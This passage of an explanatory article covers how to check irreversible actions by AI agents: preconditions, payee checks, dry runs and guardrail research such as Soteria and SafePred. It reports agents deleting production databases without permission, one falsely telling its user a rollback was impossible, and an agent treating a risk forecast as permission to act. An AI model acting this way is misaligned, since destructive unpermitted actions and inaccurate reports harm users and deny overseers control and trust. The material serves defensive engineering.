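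Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery, which took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full". These reports rely on statements from the two companies, but those statements agree, so the three-month gap in Crane's first account was temporary.

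Railway's explanation, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on the backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He did not specify which copy the company used.

He did explain why the deletion took effect at once. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the programming interface that the agent called deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Crane's ten minutes would have been fast enough to undo a deletion made through the dashboard, but no check after the agent's call could have been fast enough to reverse it.

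Within days, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay, which moved the same command, `volumeDelete`, into the class of actions where a late check can still help. A reviewer who assumed on 24 April that the dashboard's delay also applied to the API would have misclassified the command, and a reviewer who still relies on Crane's first account would misclassify it now.

The deletion was irreversible by Metere's definition, even though the data came back, because PocketOS could not restore it alone. That label seems right for planning, since recovery depended on copies Crane did not know about and on staff at another company, and it could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental companies.

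### When the agent says an action can or cannot be undone

The PocketOS agent misjudged its action both before and after taking it. It first assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. When Crane later asked for an explanation, it called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway then recovered the data.

A similar mistake nearly misled a user of Replit, whose AI agent builds software on request. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business network SaaStr, was trying it out, even though he had told it to make no changes. According to Lemkin, the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*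 reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and said the data had been restored.

An agent may skip a necessary check if it wrongly believes it can undo an action, and if it wrongly reports a loss as permanent, people may stop looking for a way to reverse it while they still can. Both claims are predictions about somebody else's system, and a fluent explanation is not evidence for them.

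The class should therefore be set in the tool's contract, where the agent cannot edit it. The risk label in Contract2Tool's contracts would be a natural place for it. Beside the label, the reviewer can record how to reverse the action, how long reversal remains possible, who can carry it out and when someone last confirmed these details. The best way to confirm them for storage is to delete a test volume through the same interface, with the same kind of token, and restore it. After a real deletion, somebody should stop the agent from writing anything more, try the documented recovery and call the provider before accepting that the data is lost.

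### The three steps of the example plan

Here are the answers for each step, assuming that the emails leave through the company's own mail server without a delay.

| Question | $4,800 instant transfer | 1,200 emails | Cable cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the changed state? | The supplier's bank | The customers' mail servers | The company |
| Who has already seen it? | The supplier, perhaps within seconds | Any customer who has opened the message | Perhaps nobody |
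| How long is the window? | None once the bank credits the supplier | Only while a message waits in the company's queue | None once the blade is through |
| What does reversal cost? | Staff time, and legal fees if the supplier refuses | No true reversal; a correction costs time and some trust | No true reversal; a new piece costs material and machine time |
| Whose consent does it need? | The supplier's | No consent would remove what customers have read | Nobody's |
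| Can a late check withdraw the effect? | No | No, except for messages still in the queue | No |

The cable shows that ownership alone does not determine whether a late check can still help. The company owns both pieces and needs nobody's permission to work on them, but it cannot join them into the original cable. Measuring after the cut still helps if the piece is too long, because the company can cut it again, but a piece that is too short cannot be used for this order.

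Whether a late check can help with the payment or the emails depends on how the agent sends them. If the company scheduled an ordinary bank transfer for the next morning, it could usually cancel the order until the bank processed it. A check that compared the amount with the invoice a minute after the agent placed the order would leave hours to cancel. Paying by card would not help in the same way, because the supplier would control the authorization and the company would still have to ask the supplier to cancel it.

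## Moving the check ahead of the action

A late check cannot undo the payment, the delivered emails or the cut, so the agent should find out as much as it can before each step. It cannot test the postcondition yet, but it can often work out what must be true now for the postcondition to be true afterwards.

### Working backwards from the postcondition

Edsger Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, gave a method for moving the check ahead of the action. For an action S and a postcondition R, he defined the weakest precondition, wp(S, R), as the least that must hold beforehand to guarantee that S finishes and leaves R true.

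When the action assigns a new value to a variable, the method is substitution. Wherever the variable appears in the postcondition, the programmer replaces it with the expression that the action assigns to it. Suppose a payment of `a` dollars must leave at least $100 in the account:

```
action:           balance := balance - a
postcondition:    balance >= 100

wp:               (balance - a) >= 100
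                  balance >= a + 100

for a = 4,800:    balance >= 4,900
```

The $4,800 payment leaves the required $100 if the balance is $4,900, but only $99 if it is $4,899. Requiring a balance of $10,000 would also guarantee the postcondition, but it would block the payment from an account holding $6,000, which could easily afford it. The weakest precondition blocks only the payments that would break the postcondition.

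For a sequence of actions, the calculation works backward from the last one. If the bank takes a $30 fee after the payment, the balance must be at least $130 before the fee, and so at least $4,930 before the payment. An agent that checked each step separately would pay from a balance of $4,900 and only then discover that the fee would leave less than the required $100.

The calculation can also expose a bug before anyone runs the code. The faulty withdrawal routine described earlier deducted $250 when the client asked for $200. Its postcondition, `balance = old balance - 200`, becomes `balance - 250 = balance - 200`, which is false for every balance, so no precondition could make the routine correct.

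This works because the programmer can read what the routine does. A payment also depends on the supplier's bank, which may accept or reject it. If an action can have several outcomes, Dijkstra's rules require all of them to satisfy the postcondition. A rejection would leave the supplier without the money, so no check the agent makes beforehand could guarantee that "the supplier has received $4,800", and the rules, taken literally, would forbid every payment.

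A reviewer can get around this by splitting a postcondition into clauses, checking early those that yield a usable precondition, and leaving the others until after the action. The split is justified by another of Dijkstra's rules, which states that the weakest precondition for "P and Q" is the weakest precondition for P together with the one for Q.

### The three parts of a postcondition

Some clauses of a postcondition concern the request itself, such as the amount or the recipient list. Others depend on a state the agent can read beforehand, such as the balance. The remaining clauses depend on how other people, systems or materials respond, so the agent cannot check them before acting.

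| Step | Fixed by the request | Readable beforehand | Open until the action has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | The order is for $4,800 and gives the account number on the invoice | The balance is at least $4,900, the account belongs to the supplier and the invoice is unpaid | The supplier's bank credits the money |
| Email the customers | The list has 1,200 different addresses and the text gives one delivery date | The addresses belong to the affected customers and the date agrees with the production schedule | The receiving servers accept the messages and the customers read them |
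| Cut the cable | The cutting instruction gives the length on the order | The reel holds enough cable and the machine's last calibration is still valid | The blade cuts at the right point |

The comparisons that would have stopped the $48,000 payment and Citibank's transfer to Revlon's lenders belong in the first column. In the AI Village, a list of people who had agreed to receive messages would have let the agents look up whether someone had consented.

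A check that compares amounts needs an independent source. If the agent misreads the invoice and stores $48,000 as the amount due, comparing the order with that figure will not catch the error. Ordinary code should fetch the amount from the purchase order or another record that the agent did not write.

### Checking the payee's name

The owner of an account is harder to look up, because the payee's bank holds that information. Banks have traditionally routed transfers by account number without checking that the name matched. The largest banks in the United Kingdom introduced a name check called Confirmation of Payee in 2020. Since 9 October 2025, banks and other payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, for ordinary and instant euro transfers.

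Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The payer starts a transfer by giving the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the two belong together.
3. The payee's bank answers "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible".
4. After a close match, the payer sees the name on the account.

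If a verification of payee (VOP) check returns "no match" or "verification not possible", the payer's bank warns that the money might go to an account that doesn't belong to the intended payee, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025). The payer can still authorize the transfer.

An agent should not have that freedom. A sensible rule is to let it pay only after a match and to send the other three answers to a person. "Verification not possible" is an unknown verdict, and an unknown verdict should block an irreversible action.

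The reviewer should also confirm that the check runs at all, since payers who are not consumers may waive it (Siebrecht, *Verification of Payee requirements (VoP) under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*). The company in the example pays in dollars, so the European rule would not cover its transfer. The company could instead compare the account number with one that an employee has confirmed by phoning the supplier.

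A match does not show that the supplier sent the invoice or that the amount is right. The $48,000 payment would have passed this check because it went to the correct supplier.

The early reports on the European service cover its introduction. Twelve days after the service started, Luxembourg's bankers' association said in ABBL's *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector* (2025) that the sector had managed the transition well. The European Payments Council's *EPC update on payment schemes and VOP deployment* (2026) reports that 2,768 payment providers had joined the scheme by April 2026. Neither the smooth start nor the number of members measures how much fraud the check prevents. Measuring that would require comparing misdirected and fraudulent payments before and after the introduction, while allowing for fraudsters who switch to accounts in matching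 names.

### The gap between check and use

Even a correct early check can be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose the agent reads a balance of $5,000, which is above the required $4,900. Before it sends the payment, a $150 direct debit reduces the balance to $4,850. The bank accepts the $4,800 payment because the account can cover it, but the remaining $50 does not satisfy the postcondition.

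The state of a system can change between a check and the action that follows, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A faster check makes this less likely. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that examines a coding agent's next action just before it runs. The checker identifies the conditions the action depends on, such as the existence of a file, and tests them in the live workspace without changing anything. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, compared with 17.73 seconds for the strongest language model tested as a judge.

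On 2,508 actions from public records of failed runs, 94% of StateMirror's warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the warnings with the share of invalid actions caught, was 0.817. These figures imply that it missed a little over a quarter of the invalid actions. In a live trial on 79 tasks, StateMirror cut running time by 15.8%, and the agents solved as many tasks as before.

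Those savings came from actions that could not have worked as intended, such as importing a module that does not exist, so much of the benefit was in avoiding wasted steps. StateMirror also lets an action through when it cannot determine whether a condition holds. That is reasonable for a coding agent that can read an error message and try again, but a payment tool needs to block such actions by default.

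However fast the check is, another program can still act between the check and the action. To close the gap, the system that holds the state has to test the condition and make the change as one operation. A database can do this for a balance in the company's own accounts:

```
update accounts
set    balance = balance - 4800
where  id = 17 and balance >= 4900
```

If the balance has fallen below $4,900, the command reports that it changed no rows. For money in a bank account, the bank would have to offer an equivalent, such as a minimum balance that it enforces. Otherwise the company can keep a separate account for the agent's payments, with no direct debits and only one payment in progress at a time.

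The request can also change after the check. If a person approves the email and the agent then rewrites a sentence, nobody has checked the version that goes out. The program should save the approved text and recipient list and send exactly those. Staging, described below, makes this easier.

### Knight Capital's trading losses

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates how much damage can accumulate before a late check. In its example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

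A similar error occurred at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers first had to comply with the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told this function when an order was complete and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it began sending smaller orders without stopping.

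The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over $460 million.

Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions only after trades had happened. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. But PMON could not stop new orders, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

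While staff looked for the cause, the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating the old function on those as well.

A simple precondition at the router's exit would have limited the damage:

```
shares bought + shares in open orders + shares in this order
    <= shares the customer ordered
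```

A check on a position limit needs to count open orders because they may still turn into trades. The SEC found that Knight's position limits left them out. An agent's balance check can fail in the same way if it ignores payments the company has ordered but the bank has not yet deducted. If the account holds $5,000 and a $300 payment is pending, only $4,700 is available.

A check made before an action should also run after the last component that can alter the request. Most of Knight's controls against erroneous orders came before the router, which created the error. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls immediately before orders left for the market. ToolGate has a similar weakness because it tests a tool's precondition before the model writes the inputs.

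The rule also specifies who controls the check. A broker may not give control of its financial limits to the customer whose orders they restrict, because the customer would then be checking its own orders. For an agent, this means that code outside the language model should check the preconditions, and the model should not be able to change the limits.

Rule 15c3-5 also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, so there is still a check after the action. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

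### Soteria's checks on a whole plan

A router's orders are all alike, but an agent's plan can combine many tools, and an early step can make a later one impermissible. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, check the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model turns an organization's policies and tool descriptions into formal rules and contracts, and people correct them.
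2. For each task, a model writes a plan in a small programming language that allows branches.
3. Dafny, a program verifier, tries to prove that every call will meet its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the policies.
4. If a proof fails, the model receives an explanation and repairs the plan, with up to eight retries. After that, Soteria continues with the plan that came closest.
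5. While the agent works, a monitor tests each proposed call against the contracts and policies and blocks any call that would break them.
6. After each call, the monitor tests the postcondition. If it is false, Soteria aborts the run.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The airline's policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The model writes a plan that checks the booking time but not whether the customer has flown. Soteria rejects the plan while the reservation is untouched.

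Soteria's proofs about later steps rely on each earlier tool fulfilling its contract. For example, if a lookup tool's postcondition guarantees a valid reservation number, the proof treats the number as valid from then on. If a postcondition is false during the run, the proof relied on a wrong contract, so Soteria stops, whereas ToolGate tries another tool. After an empty reply from a payment tool, stopping would prevent a second payment but would not reverse the first.

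He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 long tasks from Toolathlon involving files, documents and a command line. They compared Soteria with an agent that had no enforcement and with three existing guardrail systems. "Success" means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. The figures in brackets are for whichever alternative did best.

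| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

Soteria also reached 100% conformance with every model, while no alternative exceeded 93%. Conformance means that every call met its contract and the whole run obeyed the policies, but a conforming agent may still not do what the user wanted. GPT-5.4-mini conformed on all 114 retail tasks but completed about a third of them.

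The monitor blocks calls using the same rules that define conformance, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the blocking works and does not establish that the rules are complete. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some policy rules and added missing ones.

In separate tests of the components on the airline tasks, proving plans in advance reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini, and only the monitor brought them to zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, the proofs reduced violations from 27 to 24. An agent can depart from a verified plan, so a reviewer should insist on the check immediately before each call. The plan is still useful when the monitor blocks a call, because it gives the agent a permitted way to continue.

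In Toolathlon tests by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without any enforcement, though it broke rules in 8 of them. With Soteria it completed 8, all without a violation. Giving up some usefulness for safety is probably worthwhile for irreversible actions, but the result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that agents need not trade one against the other.

### Where the contracts come from

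Soteria's proofs are only as reliable as its tool contracts. Writing the rules took a few hours for each benchmark, mostly spent reading policies and correcting the model's drafts. A company with hundreds of changing tools would find that work hard to keep up.

*Contract2Tool* tests whether language models can draft the contracts themselves. The experiments used 100 invented tools for calendars, email and documents, each with a correct contract for comparison. The models received different amounts of evidence, from a tool's name alone to its documentation plus traces (records of the state before and after a call).

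With documentation but no traces, the models identified preconditions almost perfectly (average F1 score of 1.00) but did worse on effects (0.77). The documentation might describe a calendar search as returning a list of events when the next tool needed the identifier of one event. Adding traces raised the effects score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, to 0.98, although only 77% of its contracts matched the correct ones exactly.

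The learned contracts were still good enough for choosing tools. A filter used them to show the agent only the tool that fit its next step. Across 102 tasks and four models, agents succeeded 98% of the time with learned contracts, 99% with correct contracts, and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

These results do not carry over easily to payments. The tools returned mocked results, so a wrong contract could not cause irreversible damage. The traces came mainly from successful runs, so they contain little evidence of when a tool fails. Traces for a payment tool would have to come from real payments or from a test system that behaves like the real one. *Contract2Tool* recommends human review for tools that send, delete or share things.

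With documentation alone, the models assigned the right risk label only 67% of the time on average, so a company that uses this label to record whether an action is irreversible should have a person set it.

The learned contracts are also too coarse for the balance check. They list facts from a fixed vocabulary, such as the availability of an event identifier. A contract of this kind could require that the amount matches the invoice only if somebody had already added that fact to the vocabulary and written code to establish it. For the payment step, it is simpler to write the precondition by hand:

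```
pay (invoice, account, amount)
   require   amount = amount due in the purchase records
             account = account on file for the supplier
             no payment for this invoice is complete, pending or unknown
             balance - pending payments - amount >= 100
```

The first two lines check the request, and the other two check conditions that the agent's software can read. The payment tool should evaluate all four after the model has filled in the account and the amount, and refuse the call if any is false or unknown. The third line also prevents the double payment that ToolGate's algorithm would allow, provided the tool records each attempt before it contacts the bank.

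## Rehearsing the action with a dry run

The payment contract above works only because somebody thought of each condition in advance. A dry run needs less foresight. The tool reports what an action would do without doing it, and the agent's software tests the postcondition on that report. The value of the test depends on how much of the real action the tool rehearses.

### From a permission check to an almost complete request

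Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. A customer can add a `DryRun` option to a request to make EC2 check only whether the caller has the required permissions, according to AWS's *dryRun*. EC2 returns the error code `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not, so software that treats every error as a refusal will wrongly treat `DryRunOperation` as one. Even a caller with permission may not get a server, because AWS may have none of the requested type free. For KMS, a service that manages encryption keys, the option also checks the call's parameters, as AWS explains.

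HashiCorp's Terraform is a program that creates and changes servers, networks and databases to match a written description. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes two commands. `terraform plan` reads the current state from the cloud provider, compares it with the description and lists the changes needed, without making them. `terraform apply` makes the changes. If the user saves the plan first, `apply` carries out "those exact changes". Some values don't exist yet, such as the address a provider assigns when it creates a server. The plan marks these "(known after apply)", as phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* shows. Terraform calculates the list itself, so the provider may still refuse a change on it.

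Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, rehearses almost the whole request in a server-side dry run. Its central server admits the request, fills in default values and validates the result, but does not store it, according to Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*. Admission passes the request through a series of controllers that can change or reject it. Companies can add their own controllers, including webhooks that forward the request to an outside program.

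Such a program might act on a rehearsed request as if it were real. Kubernetes therefore processes a dry run only if every controller involved has declared that it has no side effects during one (Kubernetes, 2019). Developers declare this for a webhook by setting its `sideEffects` field to `None` or `NoneOnDryRun`. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, a dry run that would reach a webhook that does not support dry runs fails with a "400: Bad Request" error.

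| Rehearsal | What runs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 `DryRun` | The permission check | Everything after the permission check |
| `terraform plan` | A comparison of the current and desired states | The provider refuses a change or assigns an unexpected value |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The whole request except storage | Storage fails, or the software does not work once it starts |

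### Testing the postcondition on a predicted state

Suppose the agent again misreads the $4,800 invoice and drafts a payment of $48,000, this time from an account that holds $60,000. If the payment tool offers a dry run, the test goes as follows.

1. The agent's software saves the current state, including the balance of $60,000 and the $4,800 due in the purchase records.
2. The tool rehearses the payment and returns a predicted state, in which the supplier has received $48,000 and the balance is $12,000.
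3. The software evaluates each clause of the postcondition. It uses the saved values wherever the postcondition contains `old`, and the predicted values everywhere else.
4. The clause "the supplier has received exactly $4,800" is false, so the software does not send the payment.
5. Had every clause been true, the software would have sent exactly the request it rehearsed, provided the state had not changed.
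6. After a real payment, it would test the postcondition again on the bank's record.

If the prediction is exact, the dry run gives the same answer as Dijkstra's weakest precondition, but only for this payment and today's balance. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the tool works, but has to repeat the dry run for every new request.

A clause should return "unknown" if it depends on values that the prediction lacks. Terraform handles its own postconditions this way, evaluating them during the plan if it already has the values and otherwise waiting until it applies the change. As with the payee check, an unknown clause should stop the payment unless the reviewer has listed it in advance as one that can be checked only after paying, such as whether the supplier's bank has credited the money.

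If the dry run shows that any clause of the postcondition would be false, that is enough reason to stop. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the request, the state the tool read and the rules it ran do not contradict the postcondition. If the postcondition omits the word "once", a duplicate payment passes the dry run, just as it would pass a check made after the payment.

### The attack on wallet previews

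The gap between check and use affects dry runs too, and thieves have exploited it. Many cryptocurrency wallets simulate a transaction and show the user the expected result before the user signs. The transaction often calls a contract, a program stored on the blockchain, whose behavior can depend on data that its owner can change.

SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* describes an attack in which a fake website offers the victim a small payment in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. When the victim tries to claim it, the wallet simulates the transaction and correctly shows a small gain. The attackers then change the contract's data so that the same transaction will empty the wallet, and the victim signs it, relying on the earlier preview.

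ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that one user lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895. The victim signed 30 seconds after the attacker's change, according to Digitpatrox's summary of ScamSniffer's account. A fresh simulation at signing would probably have exposed this theft, but an attacker could make the change between signing and execution instead. It is safer to write the expected result into the transaction as a condition, so that the blockchain cancels the transaction if the condition isn't met.

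Terraform partly guards against stale rehearsals. Each snapshot of its record carries a "lineage" identifier and a "serial" number that rises with every new snapshot. A saved plan contains both values, and `apply` runs only if they match those of the latest snapshot, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. The hosted version discards an outdated plan automatically, as HashiCorp's *modes and options* explains.

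These numbers track Terraform's record of the servers, though, not the servers themselves. If an administrator changes a server by hand, Terraform takes no new snapshot and the old plan still counts as current. A payment tool that copied this scheme would detect a change to the invoice in the company's records but not a direct debit at the bank.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Chef is a program that configures servers by installing software, writing files and starting services. Users asked for a dry-run mode as early as 2009. In *Dry-run / no-op mode*, an early discussion among Chef's users and developers, one participant warned that such a mode was "likely to tell you lies about what might really happen".

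Dry runs are difficult partly because one step may need the result of another. Suppose Chef has to install a web server and then start it. A dry run installs nothing, so Chef has no web server whose status it can check. *Chef 10.14.0.beta.1, whyrun and chef-client formatting*, the announcement of a test version, describes two ways around this. Some existing tools examined each step in isolation. Chef's developers thought this made the dry run less useful, so their "why-run" mode assumes that an earlier step would have installed the missing command and that the service would not be running.

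That assumption lets the rehearsal continue, but it can also hide a fault. If the installation step names the wrong package, why-run may report that Chef would start the web server, even though the real run would fail.

In *Why “Why-Run” Mode Is Considered Harmful*, Chef later told customers to stop using the feature. It argues that dry-run modes do not truly work because the things they manage depend on one another, and recommends testing changes in isolated environments, such as virtual machines that engineers can create quickly. This is good advice for servers, which a company can copy, but it helps less with a payment, since nobody can make a test copy of the supplier's bank.

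Others have defended a narrower use. Sean O'Meara, who worked at Opscode, the company that made Chef, suspected in *Promises, Lies, and Dry-Run Mode* that a dry run's reliability depends on how much is left to do. An administrator could then mostly trust the dry run of a server that is already 99% configured, but not that of an empty one. The programmer Henrik Warne's experience, described in *In praise of dry run* (2026), is unrelated to Chef but fits O'Meara's guess. Warne added a dry-run option to a command that generates reports and exchanges files with another server, and ended up using it almost every day. It showed him at once whether he could reach everything, whether the configuration was correct and whether the state was as expected. He was using it to check the present state, while the objections to why-run concern its predictions.

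An agent's plan can run into Chef's problem. Suppose it orders a spare part and then emails the tracking number to a customer. The number does not exist during the rehearsal, and if the agent used an invented one, the email could pass without the real number being tested. Terraform's approach of marking the value as unknown is better here, because it shows that the email must be tested again once the order has gone through.

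### Side effects and other people's reactions

A dry run can have effects of its own. AWS bills a KMS dry run like an ordinary request and counts it against the customer's quota, so an agent that rehearses every call could reach the limit and block its real calls. The Kubernetes designers listed built-in controllers with possible side effects, including one that enforces resource quotas and one that limits the rate of events.

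The `sideEffects` field also depends on the honesty and care of whoever fills it in. A webhook that declares `None` and still writes to a database will do so during a dry run. A tool that does not recognise a dry-run option may ignore it and perform the action. The reviewer should therefore try the option first on something harmless and check whether anything changed. Amazon added a dry run to Kinesis, its data-streaming service, in September 2026, and *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (Classmethod, 2026) includes a check of whether the stream stayed empty.

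A rehearsal usually leaves out other people. Hawaii's missile drills covered the staff's steps but not what the public would do after a false alert. A mail program can show the agent every message it would send, but not how customers will respond. In the AI Village, a dry run of the thank-you message to Rob Pike would have shown a correctly addressed email with the intended text.

### Predictions by language models

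Many tools have no dry run, so researchers have had language models predict what an action would do. ToolEmu (2023) used a model to imitate tools' replies so that testers could look for dangerous behaviour without running the real tools. To complete more tasks, WebDreamer (2024) described possible actions on a website and their likely outcomes in words, then used a model's scores to choose among them. Newer systems, called predictive guardrails, use similar forecasts to block actions.

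In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a dry run for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, a language model receives the screen's contents, the proposed action, the recent steps, the plan and a set of safety policies. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists the policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes changing a computer's main Python installation to get a project running, which could break other programs that rely on that installation.

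With a GPT-4o agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of office and system tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks.

These gains come from the whole system, including the revised plans, so they do not measure how good the predictions are. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by having guardrails label each step in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe steps. A safety classifier that makes no predictions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was right 89.4% of the time and raised false alarms on 2.5%. If false alarms were independent, a task of 20 safe steps would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm with SafePred and a 40% chance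 with the classifier.

Phone agents are harder to judge. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to describe the next screen in words and assess its safety. The model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. On 102 unsafe and 102 safe runs, it caught 79.4% of the unsafe ones, but only 66.4% of its warnings were correct. By those figures, it wrongly flagged about 41 of the 102 safe runs. In this test the model saw each run in full, and judging a complete run should be easier than judging an action beforehand.

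Speed matters if the software has to check every step. SeerGuard's check took about 1.7 seconds per action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the language model with a small neural network that keeps a compressed summary of the run and takes 25 milliseconds per call. In a live trial, it reached a 72.92% safety rate while preserving 90.38% of the agent's usefulness. However, it predicts the next state as a list of numbers that no person can read and outputs only risk scores, so a reviewer cannot use it to test a postcondition such as "the supplier has received exactly $4,800".

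### When forecasts become permission

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-like digital tasks. The safety score measures whether the agent stayed within its limits on tools and data.

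| Model | Safety without forecasts | Safety with optional forecasts | Safety with blocking | Completion without forecasts | Completion with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer on these tasks, but it used about 6.3 times as many tokens. Optional forecasts lowered two agents' scores. In simulated household tasks, only one of the four agents had a larger share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful with blocking.

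A higher safety score does not prove that the forecasts are accurate. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones looked safe, its safety score rose to 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. The forecasts were also generally less reliable for later steps than for the next one. Overall accuracy can hide poor forecasts because most actions are harmless. If 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, a model that misses 10 of them and raises no false alarms is still 99% accurate.

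Two of the recorded runs show how a forecast can be treated as permission to act. In one, an agent called its compliance report "an irreversible formal filing" and asked for a forecast before submitting it. The forecast put the risk at zero and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a violation of a rule on access to neighbouring cases. In the other, a guardrail blocked a simulated robot from pouring water near a live power strip and returned an instruction to switch the strip off first. The strip could not be switched off. When the robot proposed pouring again, the model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail let it pour although the strip was still live.

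A dry run built into a tool usually gives the same answer for the same request and state, but a language model predicting the action's result may not. Its prediction can reasonably add a reason to stop, but it should not replace any other check or overturn an earlier refusal when nothing has changed.

### Rehearsing the example plan

The company can rehearse all three steps before the agent pays the invoice. No step depends on another's result, so the agent does not have to invent missing values as why-run does.

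| Step | Rehearsal | What it can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | The payment tool returns the order it would send and the balance it expects | The amount, the account number and the agent's permission to pay | Whether the bank accepts the order and credits the supplier |
| Email the customers | The mail program writes 1,200 finished messages to a folder | The number of messages, duplicate addresses and the date in each text | Whether servers accept the messages, and how customers react |
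| Cut the cable | The machine's software simulates the cutting program | The programmed length and whether the machine can make the movements | Whether the cable slips or stretches, and where the blade cuts |

The rehearsal of the payment has to use the real account data. Many banks offer developers a test system with invented accounts. A rehearsal there can show that the company's code works, but not that this payment leaves enough money in the real account.

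A dry run helps most with the emails because the company's own software produces the whole message. Ordinary code can compare the date in all 1,200 messages with the production schedule, and a person can read a few of them. Cutting the cable benefits least, since a simulation would catch an instruction to cut at 12 metres instead of 1.2 but would miss a cable that isn't exactly where the program expects it.

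## Holding the effect back until the check has passed

A dry run gives the agent's software something to check, but the agent still has to make the real call afterwards, and that call can differ from the dry run. With staging, the agent makes only the real call, and the system holds back its effect while the software checks the same message or payment order that will go out if it passes.

### From the call to the release

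Suppose the agent has misread the production schedule and starts to email the 1,200 customers a wrong delivery date. With staging, the email step goes as follows.

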